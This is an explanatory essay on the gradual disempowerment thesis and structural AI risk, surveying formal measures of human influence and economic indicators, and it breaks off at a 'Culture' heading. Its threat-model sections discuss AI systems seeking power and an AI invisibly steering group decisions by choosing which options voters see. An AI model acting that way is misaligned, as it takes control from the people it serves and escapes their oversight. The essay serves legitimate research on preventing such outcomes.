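# Open research questions about gradual disempowerment and structural risk from AI

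## The thesis and the questions it leaves open

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could permanently lose their influence over society as AI gradually replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI ever seizes power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud put it forward in January 2025. They stated it in its strongest form in the title of their conference paper that year, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

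Most earlier work on such risks from AI dealt with two dangers. People might use AI to do deliberate harm, for example with a new bioweapon, or an AI with goals its makers never intended might deceive them for a while and then suddenly try to take control. Kulveit and colleagues instead describe a scenario in which AI systems do roughly what their owners ask, and people still end up without a say.

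### The argument in six claims

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by a nonprofit that gives career advice, breaks the argument into six claims. In slightly different words they are:

1. Societal systems (the economy, the state, culture and other large systems that people both shape and depend on) roughly serve human interests today.
2. Several things keep them that way: elections, consumer demand, and the fact that these systems run on human work and thought.
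3. A system that runs less on people and more on AI will serve people less well.
4. AI may win many of the key roles anyway, partly because it can carry out its instructions more ruthlessly than people do, and this could pull the systems further off course.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow, as when rich companies lean on governments.
6. People could therefore lose influence bit by bit, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

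The opening claim is loose. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that economies and governments also produce wars and pollution, but bases the claim on the long-term growth in population, wealth and life expectancy.

This could happen in the economy without anyone intending it. For example, a financial firm buys AI trading systems that beat human traders. The firm prospers, so its rivals buy them too. Some years later, a corporate board decides to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price falls because the AI had the better business strategy. The board still has all its legal powers, but using them has become too expensive.

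A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its people working, healthy and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if its revenue came mainly from taxes on AI profits, it would have little incentive to make sure that its citizens have representation. In culture, media companies might use AI to make increasingly addictive entertainment, which would change what people want and eventually how they vote.

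These examples involve two kinds of alignment, meaning the fit between a system's behaviour and what people want or need. People achieve explicit alignment through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment arises without anyone campaigning for it, because the system cannot run without human work and thought. For example, an employer has to leave workers able to come in tomorrow because it needs their labour.

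The argument depends on the claim that a system which no longer needs people will serve them less. Explicit alignment, through actions such as strikes, boycotts and votes, often depends on implicit alignment, which comes from the system's need for people. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott hurts a company only while ordinary consumers make up much of its sales. Voting is a harder case for the thesis because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, and a sceptic can reasonably argue that a constitution might keep an automated state accountable. Proponents reply that the state would have less reason to respect the vote, and that AI could also give it unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for citizens to organise in their own defence.

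Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice gradual disempowerment and act together to stop it. In their view, decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people lose out to those who give in, and companies that profit from the replacement will spend part of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion in its favour. They argue that this could end in extinction, because keeping humanity flourishing takes a large amount of resources, and a civilisation that neither needs people nor answers to them might use those resources for other things.

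Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario, and as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out, they offer no probability or timetable, and no evidence that a society-wide loss of control has begun. 80,000 Hours thinks more people should work on the problem but says it is very uncertain how likely the various versions of it are.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a more basic objection to gradual scenarios in general. It argues that they are all unrealistically simple because they assume uninterrupted technical progress and leave out how societies adopt technology. This seems only half right about Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is driven by social forces, namely competition between firms and between states. But they do not say how fast laws, habits and professions would allow AI into the roles that matter, and an account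 of AI replacing people needs that rate. The objection bears more on the extent and speed of disempowerment than on its direction.

How bad the result would be depends on whether disempowerment is relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence falls, although they may be richer than before. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs. The first can turn into the second if people's share of income falls far enough. Suppose people receive 60 per cent of all income, and the economy then grows tenfold. If their share drops to 12 per cent, their income doubles, but if it drops to 0.1 per cent, they have a sixtieth of what they started with. Which outcome people face depends on whether the economy grows faster than their share shrinks, and on whether food, land and energy stay affordable when AI-run businesses bid for them too. Even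 if people become richer, they have less say over what happens next, including whether they stay rich.

### A risk without a culprit

If the scenario came true, no single person would have caused it. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had already named this kind of problem in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time sorted the dangers of AI into two categories, misuse and accidents. Misuse risk covers people who use AI unethically, for example to fake a politician's voice. Accident risk covers systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm.

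Their main illustration is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped to bring on the war because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended, but they changed the situation in which statesmen had to decide.

Structural risk is risk that arises from how AI changes incentives and relations among people, firms and states, rather than from one accident or one misuser. One way to distinguish it is to ask how much danger would remain if the person nearest to the harm had behaved better. If that person were a bomber or a careless engineer, the danger would mostly go away. A structural risk would stay about the same, because somebody else in the same position would have done the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking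 why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking who set it off.

They also describe how AI and the structure around it can change each other. AI could change the structure if better data processing let one state find another's hidden missiles, because both would then have reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI took part in the fighting. An example of the structure changing AI comes from Uber, whose self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Gradual disempowerment requires both effects at once. Competition pushes firms and governments to hand work to AI, and the handover then changes what they need from people.

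In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author warn against asking what fraction of AI risk is structural. They treat structure first of all as a perspective that also applies to accidents and misuse, so the fractions would not sum to 100%. They do allow a looser category for risks in which incentives matter most, and they include scenarios where competent people without bad intentions hand control to AI because they would otherwise fall behind. Gradual disempowerment is a scenario of this kind.

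The label affects who works on a risk. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety researchers build their strategy around misuse and misalignment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) They call structural risks a much bigger category in which each risk often needs its own approach, though they expect much of the technical work to help with these risks too. This focus is reasonable for a company, but it leaves the rest of the work on structural risks to others. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the field would need many more social scientists and historians for that work.

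### What the proponents want to know

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They have been fairly open about what they do not know, as three lists show.

The January 2025 paper has the shortest list, with three research priorities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) restates them as distinguishing AI that usefully extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically compromised, and measuring how well interventions work. Raymond Douglas published a much longer list in May 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), of what he would work on if he had far more time. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026) gives the third list, the themes of a workshop in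 Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026: political economy, the role of AI, and cultural and moral change. The three lists overlap a good deal, and their contents fall into five questions.

**What is human influence, and how could anyone measure it?** The priority of telling whether AI extends or displaces human influence is harder to meet than it sounds. EconoTimes describes an April 2026 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on more than 20 companies, where workers had moved from operating processes by hand to supervising automated ones. Readers could see that as a promotion or as the last stage before redundancy. Douglas wants a portfolio of indicators (AI's share of economic output is an obvious candidate) that also allows for important things that are hard to count. He also worries about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people aim at it.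 Gradual disempowerment itself is still loosely defined. Even for military AI alone, the 2026 arms-control paper calls for a formal framework that defines it clearly.

**Which feedback loops matter most?** Losses in one system may speed up losses in another, and the search for thresholds aims to find the point where this process sustains itself. Douglas thinks some readers define the thesis too narrowly when they treat it as being only about competition, because a technology can make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive edge, as certain drugs do. He asks which problems a world government able to regulate competition would fix and which would remain. He wants studies of past shifts in power, including the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy and a trading company's rule over India. He also asks how disempowerment would unfold alongside the other dangers.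 He guesses that putting all advanced AI into one nationalised laboratory would ease the race between developers but make a coup more likely.

**What kind of alignment research would help?** Kulveit and colleagues hold that making each AI system follow its designer's intentions is not enough. According to several of the objections that Douglas collected, it would be enough, because people with aligned AI could copy whatever strategy their rivals use to gain influence, or ask the AI to solve the problem. Douglas would like someone to set out the strongest version of each objection and the extra assumptions it needs. For technical work, he proposes simulations with hundreds of interacting AI agents, tests that reward AI for working well with people instead of replacing them, and a theory of how a civilisation and its members shape each other's goals. The workshop's questions about what roles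 AI might take in society, and what forces will shape its dispositions, are also relevant.

**Which institutions would keep serving people?** The workshop organisers ask how political systems can adapt to a world where humans are no longer necessary. Many economic models take property rights as given, but Douglas expects that these rights will not keep people influential by default. He wants researchers to treat property, currency and legal rights as things that can fail, and to ask when they have failed before. Norway is on his reading list because it has large oil revenues yet does not behave like a rentier state, one that lives on such income and depends little on taxing its people. He considers red tape "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". The remaining priority from the 2025 paper, measuring whether interventions work, also belongs under this question.

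**What outcome should people aim for?** Proponents are least sure about this question. In their announcement, the organisers of the first workshop in the series, in July 2025, said they hoped to learn which good arrangements, "if any", would be stable. Douglas asks what part paternalism should play, whether society could keep running at human speed for a while, and how the world would have to look in three years for people to feel that things were going well. He insists that never building AGI is one candidate for the best future. The talks announced for Berkeley show how widely the answers differ. Krueger was to speak on the mechanics of pausing AGI, and Seb Krier on bargaining at very large scale. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility of a society controlled by benevolent AI in which people are happy, which some would call a catastrophe and others a utopia.

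### Four tests for a question

Duvenaud wants to ground speculation about this future in evidence, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Some questions are far easier to study with evidence than others. Douglas thinks a capable undergraduate could make useful progress on many of his projects in 10 to 20 hours, but his best guess is that the theory of how civilisations and their members align will have to wait until early AGI systems can help. A question is answerable soon if it is likely to get a well-supported answer within about three years, and to qualify it should pass four tests.

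*Would two researchers classify the same case alike?* The Uber crash suggests they might not. Whittlestone and her co-author wrote that one could describe it as an accident, with some incompetence on the engineers' part. A commenter objected that the engineers had surely known the car would be less safe and had decided to look good anyway. Nobody disputed the facts about the brake. If a term leaves that much room for interpretation, two teams can study the same firm and report opposite results, each correct under its own reading of the term. Finer terms may fix this. Another comment on the post pointed out that law has separate words for intent, known side effects, recklessness, negligence and accident.

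*Do the data exist, or can researchers collect them now?* Measuring change requires a baseline. If nobody records how a ministry makes its decisions while people still make them, researchers will not be able to reconstruct that baseline later. Access is also an obstacle, because companies and governments hold many of the relevant records, and Douglas notes that governments may themselves have reasons to reduce human influence in the long run.

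*Is there a comparison that separates cause from coincidence?* Historians still argue over the railways' role in the outbreak of war in 1914, partly because it happened only once. Firms that adopt AI early already differ from other firms. They may be richer or short of staff, so a before-and-after figure from them is weak evidence of what AI did. Better comparisons come from chance, as when an experimenter decides by lot who gets the tool, or from accidents of timing, as when a rule takes effect in one region a year before it does in a neighbouring one.

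*Would a finding from today's partly automated society carry over to a fully automated one?* Careful work can fail this test more easily than the others. Suppose a process has ten steps and AI takes over nine. The person doing the tenth can still halt the process by walking out, and may even have more bargaining power than before, because the other nine steps now depend on that one person. Automating the tenth step removes that power. A researcher who measured the remaining workers' influence at every stage up to the ninth could see it rising and wrongly predict that it would rise again at the tenth. A finding carries over only if the mechanism behind it does not depend on the process still needing a person.

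## What collective human influence means

Some researchers define human influence by who has the votes to settle a decision. Others define it by how many different futures a person could bring about, or by what that person could secure against opposition. These definitions give the same answer in easy cases, such as a prisoner in a cell, but different answers in several of the cases that make gradual disempowerment hard to recognise.

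### Who can settle a decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, is the most direct attempt to define influence for a group. It builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make joint decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive as soon as any one member left.

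One proposal for measuring collective human influence uses three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the composition of the minimal ones, including their mix of humans and AI systems. It also describes three ways AI can erode human agency. Humans may lose their places in decision-making, AI systems may gain a say in decisions, or AI systems may choose which options reach the humans who decide.

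As an illustration, take a board of five that decides by simple majority. Any three members can carry a motion, and there are ten ways to pick three members from five, so the board has ten minimal decisive coalitions. Their composition changes as AI systems take over seats:

| Humans | AI systems | Wholly human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | Wholly AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
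| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Replacing one human removes six of the ten wholly human coalitions, although the remaining four humans can still outvote the AI system. Going from three humans to two removes only the last one. But if the humans tend to agree, this step matters most, because three AI systems can then pass anything without them. If the humans usually disagree, the earlier steps matter more, because each human increasingly needs an AI system's vote to win. So the number of wholly human coalitions is hard to interpret without knowing how the humans vote.

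People can also lose influence while composition stays the same. If the board shrinks to three humans, every coalition is still wholly human, but two people have lost their seats. This loss appears in the size of the minimal coalitions, which falls from three members to two.

An AI system can influence a group's decisions without legally holding a seat. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes AI systems as "effectively" becoming members of the groups that decide. A board member who always votes as her AI assistant recommends has arguably given it her vote. Researchers have to decide how to record such a member before they can measure collective human influence.

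The third route is the hardest to detect. Suppose all five members are human again, but an AI system picks the two options they vote on. The company could close a plant, sell it or modernise it. Two members rank the options close, sell, modernise; two rank them sell, modernise, close; and one ranks them modernise, close, sell. Closing therefore beats selling by three votes to two, selling beats modernising by four to one, and modernising beats closing by three to two. The AI system can get any of the three results by choosing the pair, even though humans cast every vote and all ten minimal coalitions are still wholly human.

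Preferences often don't form a circle like this. The AI system then has less room to influence the outcome, but it can still leave out the option that would have beaten the others. Boudreaux calls this route practically invisible because people never hear of the options the system excludes.

Moon and Boudreaux include agenda control in their model, so the example is an objection to counting votes, not to their whole approach. A researcher could treat the choice of options as a separate decision, and here the decisive coalition for that decision is a single AI system. But the AI system took its options from a report that somebody wrote, using data that somebody else chose. Anyone using the definition has to decide where a decision begins, and different starting points will give different counts.

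The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. That coalition could be an AI system that settled everything, or a human dictator. The condition also holds if our five humans switch to deciding only by unanimity, because the whole board is then the only decisive coalition. Each member would have a veto, so they would hardly be disempowered. The condition is alarming only if the coalition is small or contains few humans. Whether a society could leave such a state is a separate question about dynamics.

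### What a person could bring about

AI researchers have developed a different family of definitions, which start from a single agent and its options. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, open with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes even with no bottle in sight, because it is useful to have options. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, puts a number on this. It treats the world as a communication channel that runs from an agent's actions to what the agent later observes, and it equals the capacity of that channel:

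$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Here *s* is the agent's current situation, *A* is its action and *S′* is its later observation. *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The maximum covers every probability distribution *p(a)* the agent might use to choose its actions, so the formula measures the influence the agent could have, whether or not it uses that influence. If every action has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes it can reach. Someone who can walk into any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and someone in a locked cell has 0.

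The formula contains no goals. Klyubin and colleagues saw this as a strength, because the same measure could then apply to money in a bank account, status among chimpanzees or the sugar around a bacterium. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, brought goals back in. They understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and define a quantity called POWER, which is the average value that an agent could attain across many possible goals:

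$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

*R* represents a possible goal by giving each state of the world a value. *D* is a probability distribution over such goals. *V\** is the highest total value the agent could collect from *s* onwards, where the discount rate γ (between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting *R(s)* leaves out the value of the current state, which the agent can't control, and the fraction in front converts the total to a value per step. Suppose each state's value is drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state for ever has a POWER of 1/2, the average draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

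POWER depends on which goals go into *D*. Turner and colleagues note that if being in a dead end is the only thing of value, the dead end has maximal POWER. Their theorems avoid this problem by comparing states across most distributions. That is enough to show that AI systems would tend to seek power, but anyone quantifying human influence still has to decide which goals count, and how much.

### Buttons without labels

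Both formulas face a simple objection. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* describes a hypothetical in which an AI hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. That person is not particularly empowered.

Suppose the remote has 1,000 buttons, each with a different outcome, and the holder gets one press. Her empowerment is about 10 bits. If the outcomes have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, her POWER is about 0.999, because the best of 1,000 random draws is nearly always close to 1. Both figures are the same whether or not the buttons are labeled. But without labels she can only press at random, and she gets an average value of 1/2, the same as if she had no choice.

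Turner and colleagues were aware of the problem. They point out that any reader of their paper could follow a policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore replace the best possible policy in the formula with the best one the agent knows. Their example has five final states, two of which the agent is very unlikely ever to discover how to reach. If the states' values are evenly spread, the revised POWER is 1/2 while the agent acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five.

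Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how badly empowerment can mislead. They compare it with individual power, a measure due to Heitzig and Potham:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

*C* is the probability that a person would attain goal *g* if she pursued it as she actually would, not in the best possible way. It can also give less weight to later success. The exponent ζ is at least 1, and higher values give more weight to goals she can attain reliably. With ζ = 1, the holder of the remote has about 10 bits of individual power if the buttons have labels. If they don't, she has a one in 1,000 chance of attaining each goal. These chances add up to 1, so her individual power is 0.

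In one example, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and an assistant decides which controls will respond to her. It can give her seven working switches that affect none of her goals, or controls that let her reach whichever goal she has. The switches give her 9 bits of empowerment and the useful controls only about 3.7, so an assistant that maximised her empowerment would choose the switches. In another example, someone has crossed the wires on her controls, so that pursuing one goal brings about the other. An observer can infer what she wanted from the outcome just as well as before, but her success rate has fallen from 90 per cent to zero.

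The measures diverge in ordinary cases as well as in these extreme ones, which were built to make a point. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments without useless switches or crossed wires. In just 57.8 per cent of them, the situation with the highest empowerment was also the one whose outcomes revealed most about the person's goal.

A holder with plenty of time could learn what the buttons do by pressing them. The objection is therefore strongest where each press is harmful or permanent, as with many political decisions.

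### What a person can still guarantee

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) criticises both POWER and empowerment and offers a stricter definition. POWER needs a distribution over goals, and it mixes control with luck, since someone who receives great rewards whatever she does will score highly. Empowerment has no connection to anyone's welfare, so we cannot infer from a loss of empowerment what people can still attain by their own standards.

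Oberman's definition asks what a person could secure even if the AI advising her turned against her. She follows its advice in a share ε of her actions, and otherwise does what she had planned:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

Here *u* is a possible set of preferences and *x* is the state of the world. The person chooses the plan π that does best against the most damaging messages σ. Repeating the calculation for every possible *u* gives one guarantee for each set of preferences, and one situation gives her more power than another only if none of its guarantees is lower. Many situations therefore can't be ranked. For example, a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere can't be ranked against each other, because each has something the other lacks.

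Oberman takes the worst-case standard from Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, on which people are unfree if somebody can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. The standard may seem unfair because most advisers are not enemies, and anyone who thinks power depends on what actually happens will find it too pessimistic. It also leaves out one benefit of advice. The model does not let a person's own plan depend on what the adviser tells her, so it cannot represent someone who hears a recommendation, learns from it and then does something else.

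### Four hard cases

A woman who lets an AI system manage her savings, and can take the job back tomorrow, has lost little empowerment or POWER, because both measure what she could do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also hold that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. A coalition count could show that she has lost influence or that she has kept it, depending on whether the researcher records the AI system that makes the trades or the woman who can dismiss it.

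Oberman's definition is stricter because it holds a person's reliance ε on the system fixed when calculating what she can guarantee. If she almost always follows the system, she can guarantee very little. This seems wrong for someone who would notice bad results and step in, but right for someone who has forgotten how to. Both have much the same formal right to take the task back, just as the corporate board in the first section kept all its legal powers. A useful definition would therefore have to include the time, money and skill needed to exercise that right.

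In a hypothetical comfortable population, everyone has a good income and chooses their own home, friends and hobbies, but AI systems settle all questions of law, investment and defence. Humans have no influence left by a coalition count over those questions. Empowerment and POWER are high if the researcher includes only options in private life, where people may have more than anyone has today, but low if the researcher includes only options for changing the course of society, since people have almost none.

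Sienicki and Sienicki take the more pessimistic reading, since they define permanent disempowerment so that people could survive and prosper in it. Oberman explains why with a small example. Each round, a person can do a valuable task worth 1 or an easy one worth nothing, and a kind adviser always recommends what she would have done anyway. She gets the full value every round. But if she follows advice 90 per cent of the time, she can guarantee herself only 0.1 per round, however kind the adviser is now, because that is all she would get if the adviser started recommending the easy task.

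Some people will doubt that this is a loss. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* wonders whether the humans in Iain Banks's Culture novels, who have no real power over the machine Minds around them, are empowered, pets or both, and asks whether society empowers the typical person today. This is a fair challenge, because most people already have very little say over law or investment. The change for any one of them might be small, but they would lose the influence they have together.

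A majority could vote freely, have its votes count, and get what it votes for, even though an AI system has shaped what it wants. Political theorists have argued about similar cases for decades, and Oberman sets out their positions. Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as getting people to do what they would not otherwise do. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep options off the table, known as agenda control. Steven Lukes added the power to shape what people want, and noted that people subject to it report no grievance.

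None of the formal definitions deals with this last kind of power. Every decisive coalition is still human, people still attain the goals they have, and Oberman leaves changes in what a person wants to future work. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of how people lose power in their everyday use of AI, comes closer because it requires authenticity, so people who act on values that are not really their own do not count as empowered.

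Collective human influence should probably count only wishes that are people's own, but these are very hard to identify because parents, schools, churches and advertisers have always shaped what people want. One possible test is whether people would accept the influence on their wishes once they understood it, but a system good enough at shaping wishes could shape that answer too. Researchers can find out whether a system changed how people vote, but they would need a theory of which wishes are people's own to call the change a loss of influence.

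In the small human elite case, a few hundred people control all the important AI systems, and nobody else has any say. Humans as a species have lost no influence, since every minimal decisive coalition is human, but most people have lost nearly all of theirs. Moon and Boudreaux's end state would cover this case if the few hundred always had to act together, but their composition metric alone would show no loss.

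A coalition count can also miss an elite that holds power through AI. In the earlier example of a board with three humans and two AI systems, if both AI systems vote as the chair instructs, the chair controls three of the five votes and decides everything. The count would still be nine mixed coalitions and one wholly human one. It therefore needs to record whose orders each AI system follows, as well as which members are AI.

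Rule by an elite is a form of gradual disempowerment if "people" in the thesis means most humans, and a different problem if it means humanity as a whole. The argument about taxes and strikes concerns most humans, because the state and employers would stop needing ordinary citizens. On that reading, most people could lose their influence while an elite keeps its own.

### Adding up individuals

Adding up individuals' influence can overestimate or underestimate their collective influence. Researchers therefore cannot rely on studying people one at a time, although that is much easier than studying a society.

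Two people stand at opposite ends of a staircase, each with a switch for the same lamp. If one leaves her switch alone, the other fully controls the lamp and has 1 bit of empowerment. The same holds in reverse, so their individual empowerments add up to 2 bits, although the lamp has only two states and the pair together control 1 bit. If each instead secretly flips a coin to decide whether to press, neither can affect the odds of the lamp being on, and the sum is 0, even though they could have controlled the lamp together if they had talked. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups (2026)* likewise finds that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

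Voting has the same structure. No single member of the five-person board can guarantee any result against the other four, so adding up what each can guarantee alone gives zero, yet any three members can guarantee any result by acting together. A coalition count captures this but overstates the group's influence, because it assumes that any three members who agree can find each other and act. If AI made it harder for citizens to organise, as proponents of the thesis fear, collective influence could fall without any change in voting rights or in what each person can do alone. Collective influence therefore needs to be defined for the group as a whole, taking into account how well its members can coordinate.

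Adding up people's influence also hides inequality. Ten people with one unit of influence each have the same total as a group in which one person has ten units and the other nine have none. If we instead add up the square roots of each person's influence, so that each extra unit counts for less the more a person already has, the equal group scores 10 and the unequal one about 3.2. No observation could show which method is correct, because the choice reflects how much one cares about the distribution.

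### Augmentation or displacement

Kulveit and colleagues ask for a distinction between AI extending human abilities and AI displacing human influence. Figures on how much people use AI are not enough to make it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who use AI to write all their code have not necessarily lost any power that matters. The post contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with one who prompts an AI and picks from the results, which is more like curating. A commenter adds that a piano lets people compose music they could hardly work out with their voice alone, whereas programming sound waves directly makes every possible sound available but does not empower people in the same way.

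These examples fit the capability measure well. On that measure, AI augments a person if it makes her more likely to attain the goals she might have. This definition is workable for one person and one kind of task, provided that researchers say what they are comparing her with.

Suppose a driver can find 60 out of 100 addresses in her city unaided and 95 with a navigation app. After a year of using the app, she can find only 40 without it. (The numbers are invented, though Oberman describes a similar driver.) She can find more addresses with the app than she could before she had it, but if it fails or starts steering her towards paying businesses, she is in a weaker position than when she began. Both comparisons are correct, and a study that gave only one would be misleading. It would be even more misleading to take the app away for a day and call the gap of 55 addresses its benefit, because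 she used to find 20 of them by herself.

A more serious gap in all the definitions is the influence people have because others need them. Suppose AI lets one accountant do the work of ten. She can achieve far more than before, so the capability measure counts her as augmented. But her firm no longer needs the other nine, and if it could also replace her within an afternoon, threatening to resign would give her little leverage. The measure would capture this only if the researcher had listed "make the firm change its mind" among her goals.

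In coalition terms, workers usually have the power to block. On a five-member board, any three members can either block or decide, so the same groups hold both powers. Factory workers, however, may decide almost nothing and still be able to stop everything. The thesis depends heavily on strikes and on the state's need for taxpayers, so a suitable definition of influence should count the groups whose refusal would halt a system as well as those whose agreement determines its choices.

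People can also lose influence as a group when AI augments individuals rather than replacing them. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI. These teams might be more efficient than human-only teams even if their work expressed systematically different values. In that case, everyone on the teams would have a job and produce more, but economically and culturally important work would still drift away from what people value.

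The proponents' question has an answer only once someone specifies whose influence is at stake, over which outcomes, and compared with what. For example, researchers could soon answer whether a tool helps a bank's loan officers make the decisions they would defend on reflection, and whether the officers could still make them without it. That question is specific enough for two researchers to classify the same bank alike. The question about society as a whole is too general to answer soon, because it depends on whether an elite's influence counts as human influence, whether private comfort makes up for lost control, and which wishes are people's own. More data would not settle any of these, so the general question is likely to stay partly a dispute about values.

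## Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues list indicators that might reveal gradual disempowerment in the economy, culture and the state. Most of them measure how much AI does or how much people earn by working. Inferring how much influence people have from these indicators requires further evidence, and two figures from 2026 illustrate how much of that evidence is missing.

### The economy

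The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. In the United States it stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, so a lasting fall would suggest that the economy needs people less. Statistical agencies publish the underlying data every quarter, so it is the best documented of the indicators. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employee pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter (*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*). Gross domestic income measures the same output as GDP by adding up the income earned from producing it. That put 2026 on course to be the first year in which the share was below half since records began in 1929.

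The long-run figure of 60 and the employee-pay figure of 49.6 are not comparable, because only the first includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working. Even a fall within one series can have causes that have little to do with human influence. For example, gross domestic income includes depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages. A boom in short-lived AI chips therefore raises the total and lowers labour's share, even if every worker keeps the same job at the same pay.

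The labour share can also rise while most workers become dispensable. Suppose a firm pays 100 employees $100,000 each and makes $10 million in profit, so that half its income goes to labour. It then replaces 90 of them with AI and pays the remaining ten $1.2 million each to supervise. If profit stays the same, labour's share rises to about 55 per cent, even though 90 people have lost whatever leverage they had over the firm.

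Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. This would show whether income that workers lose goes to AI or to landlords. Standard national accounts don't include an AI share because they treat AI as something that firms buy or own, and count its earnings as those firms' profits. To add one, statisticians would have to decide how to value AI's contribution. If an AI system drafts a contract for $2 and a lawyer used to charge $2,000, AI's contribution is $2 when measured by price, but $2,000 when measured by the work it replaced. Measured by price, AI's share could fall even as AI took over nearly all legal drafting.

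The fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI measures influence more directly. It would detect a company whose managers kept their jobs but stopped making the decisions, though it would miss one whose managers chose among options an AI system had picked. It also depends heavily on which decisions count as major, since a retailer's thousands of small pricing decisions may matter more than its annual strategy meeting, and only the companies hold the records. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, which should be easier to audit because payments leave a trail.

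Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. It published the estimate in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

Suppose Anthropic's staff led 100 units of work in February and Claude led almost none. If the staff still led 100 units in August and Claude led another 35, Claude's share would be 26 per cent and people would be leading as much as before. Claude's share would also be 26 per cent if the total had stayed at 100 and people now led 74. Even then, the staff might have handed over only the work they cared least about and still be choosing what to research. Claude could also have a great deal of influence while leading 5 per cent of the work,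 if that 5 per cent included deciding which ideas got computing time.

So neither the 49.6 nor the 26 per cent is evidence by itself that anyone lost influence. Forecasts of adoption have the same weakness. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) expected AI to assist in 18 per cent of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time, but assistance could be good or bad for the people assisted. Some researchers are still looking for better economic series. MATS's *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine*, a project description from a research training programme, asks for robust trends that would predict disempowerment, "like 'a METR graph for job loss'". (METR is an evaluation group known for its graph of how long a task AI can complete.)

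### Culture

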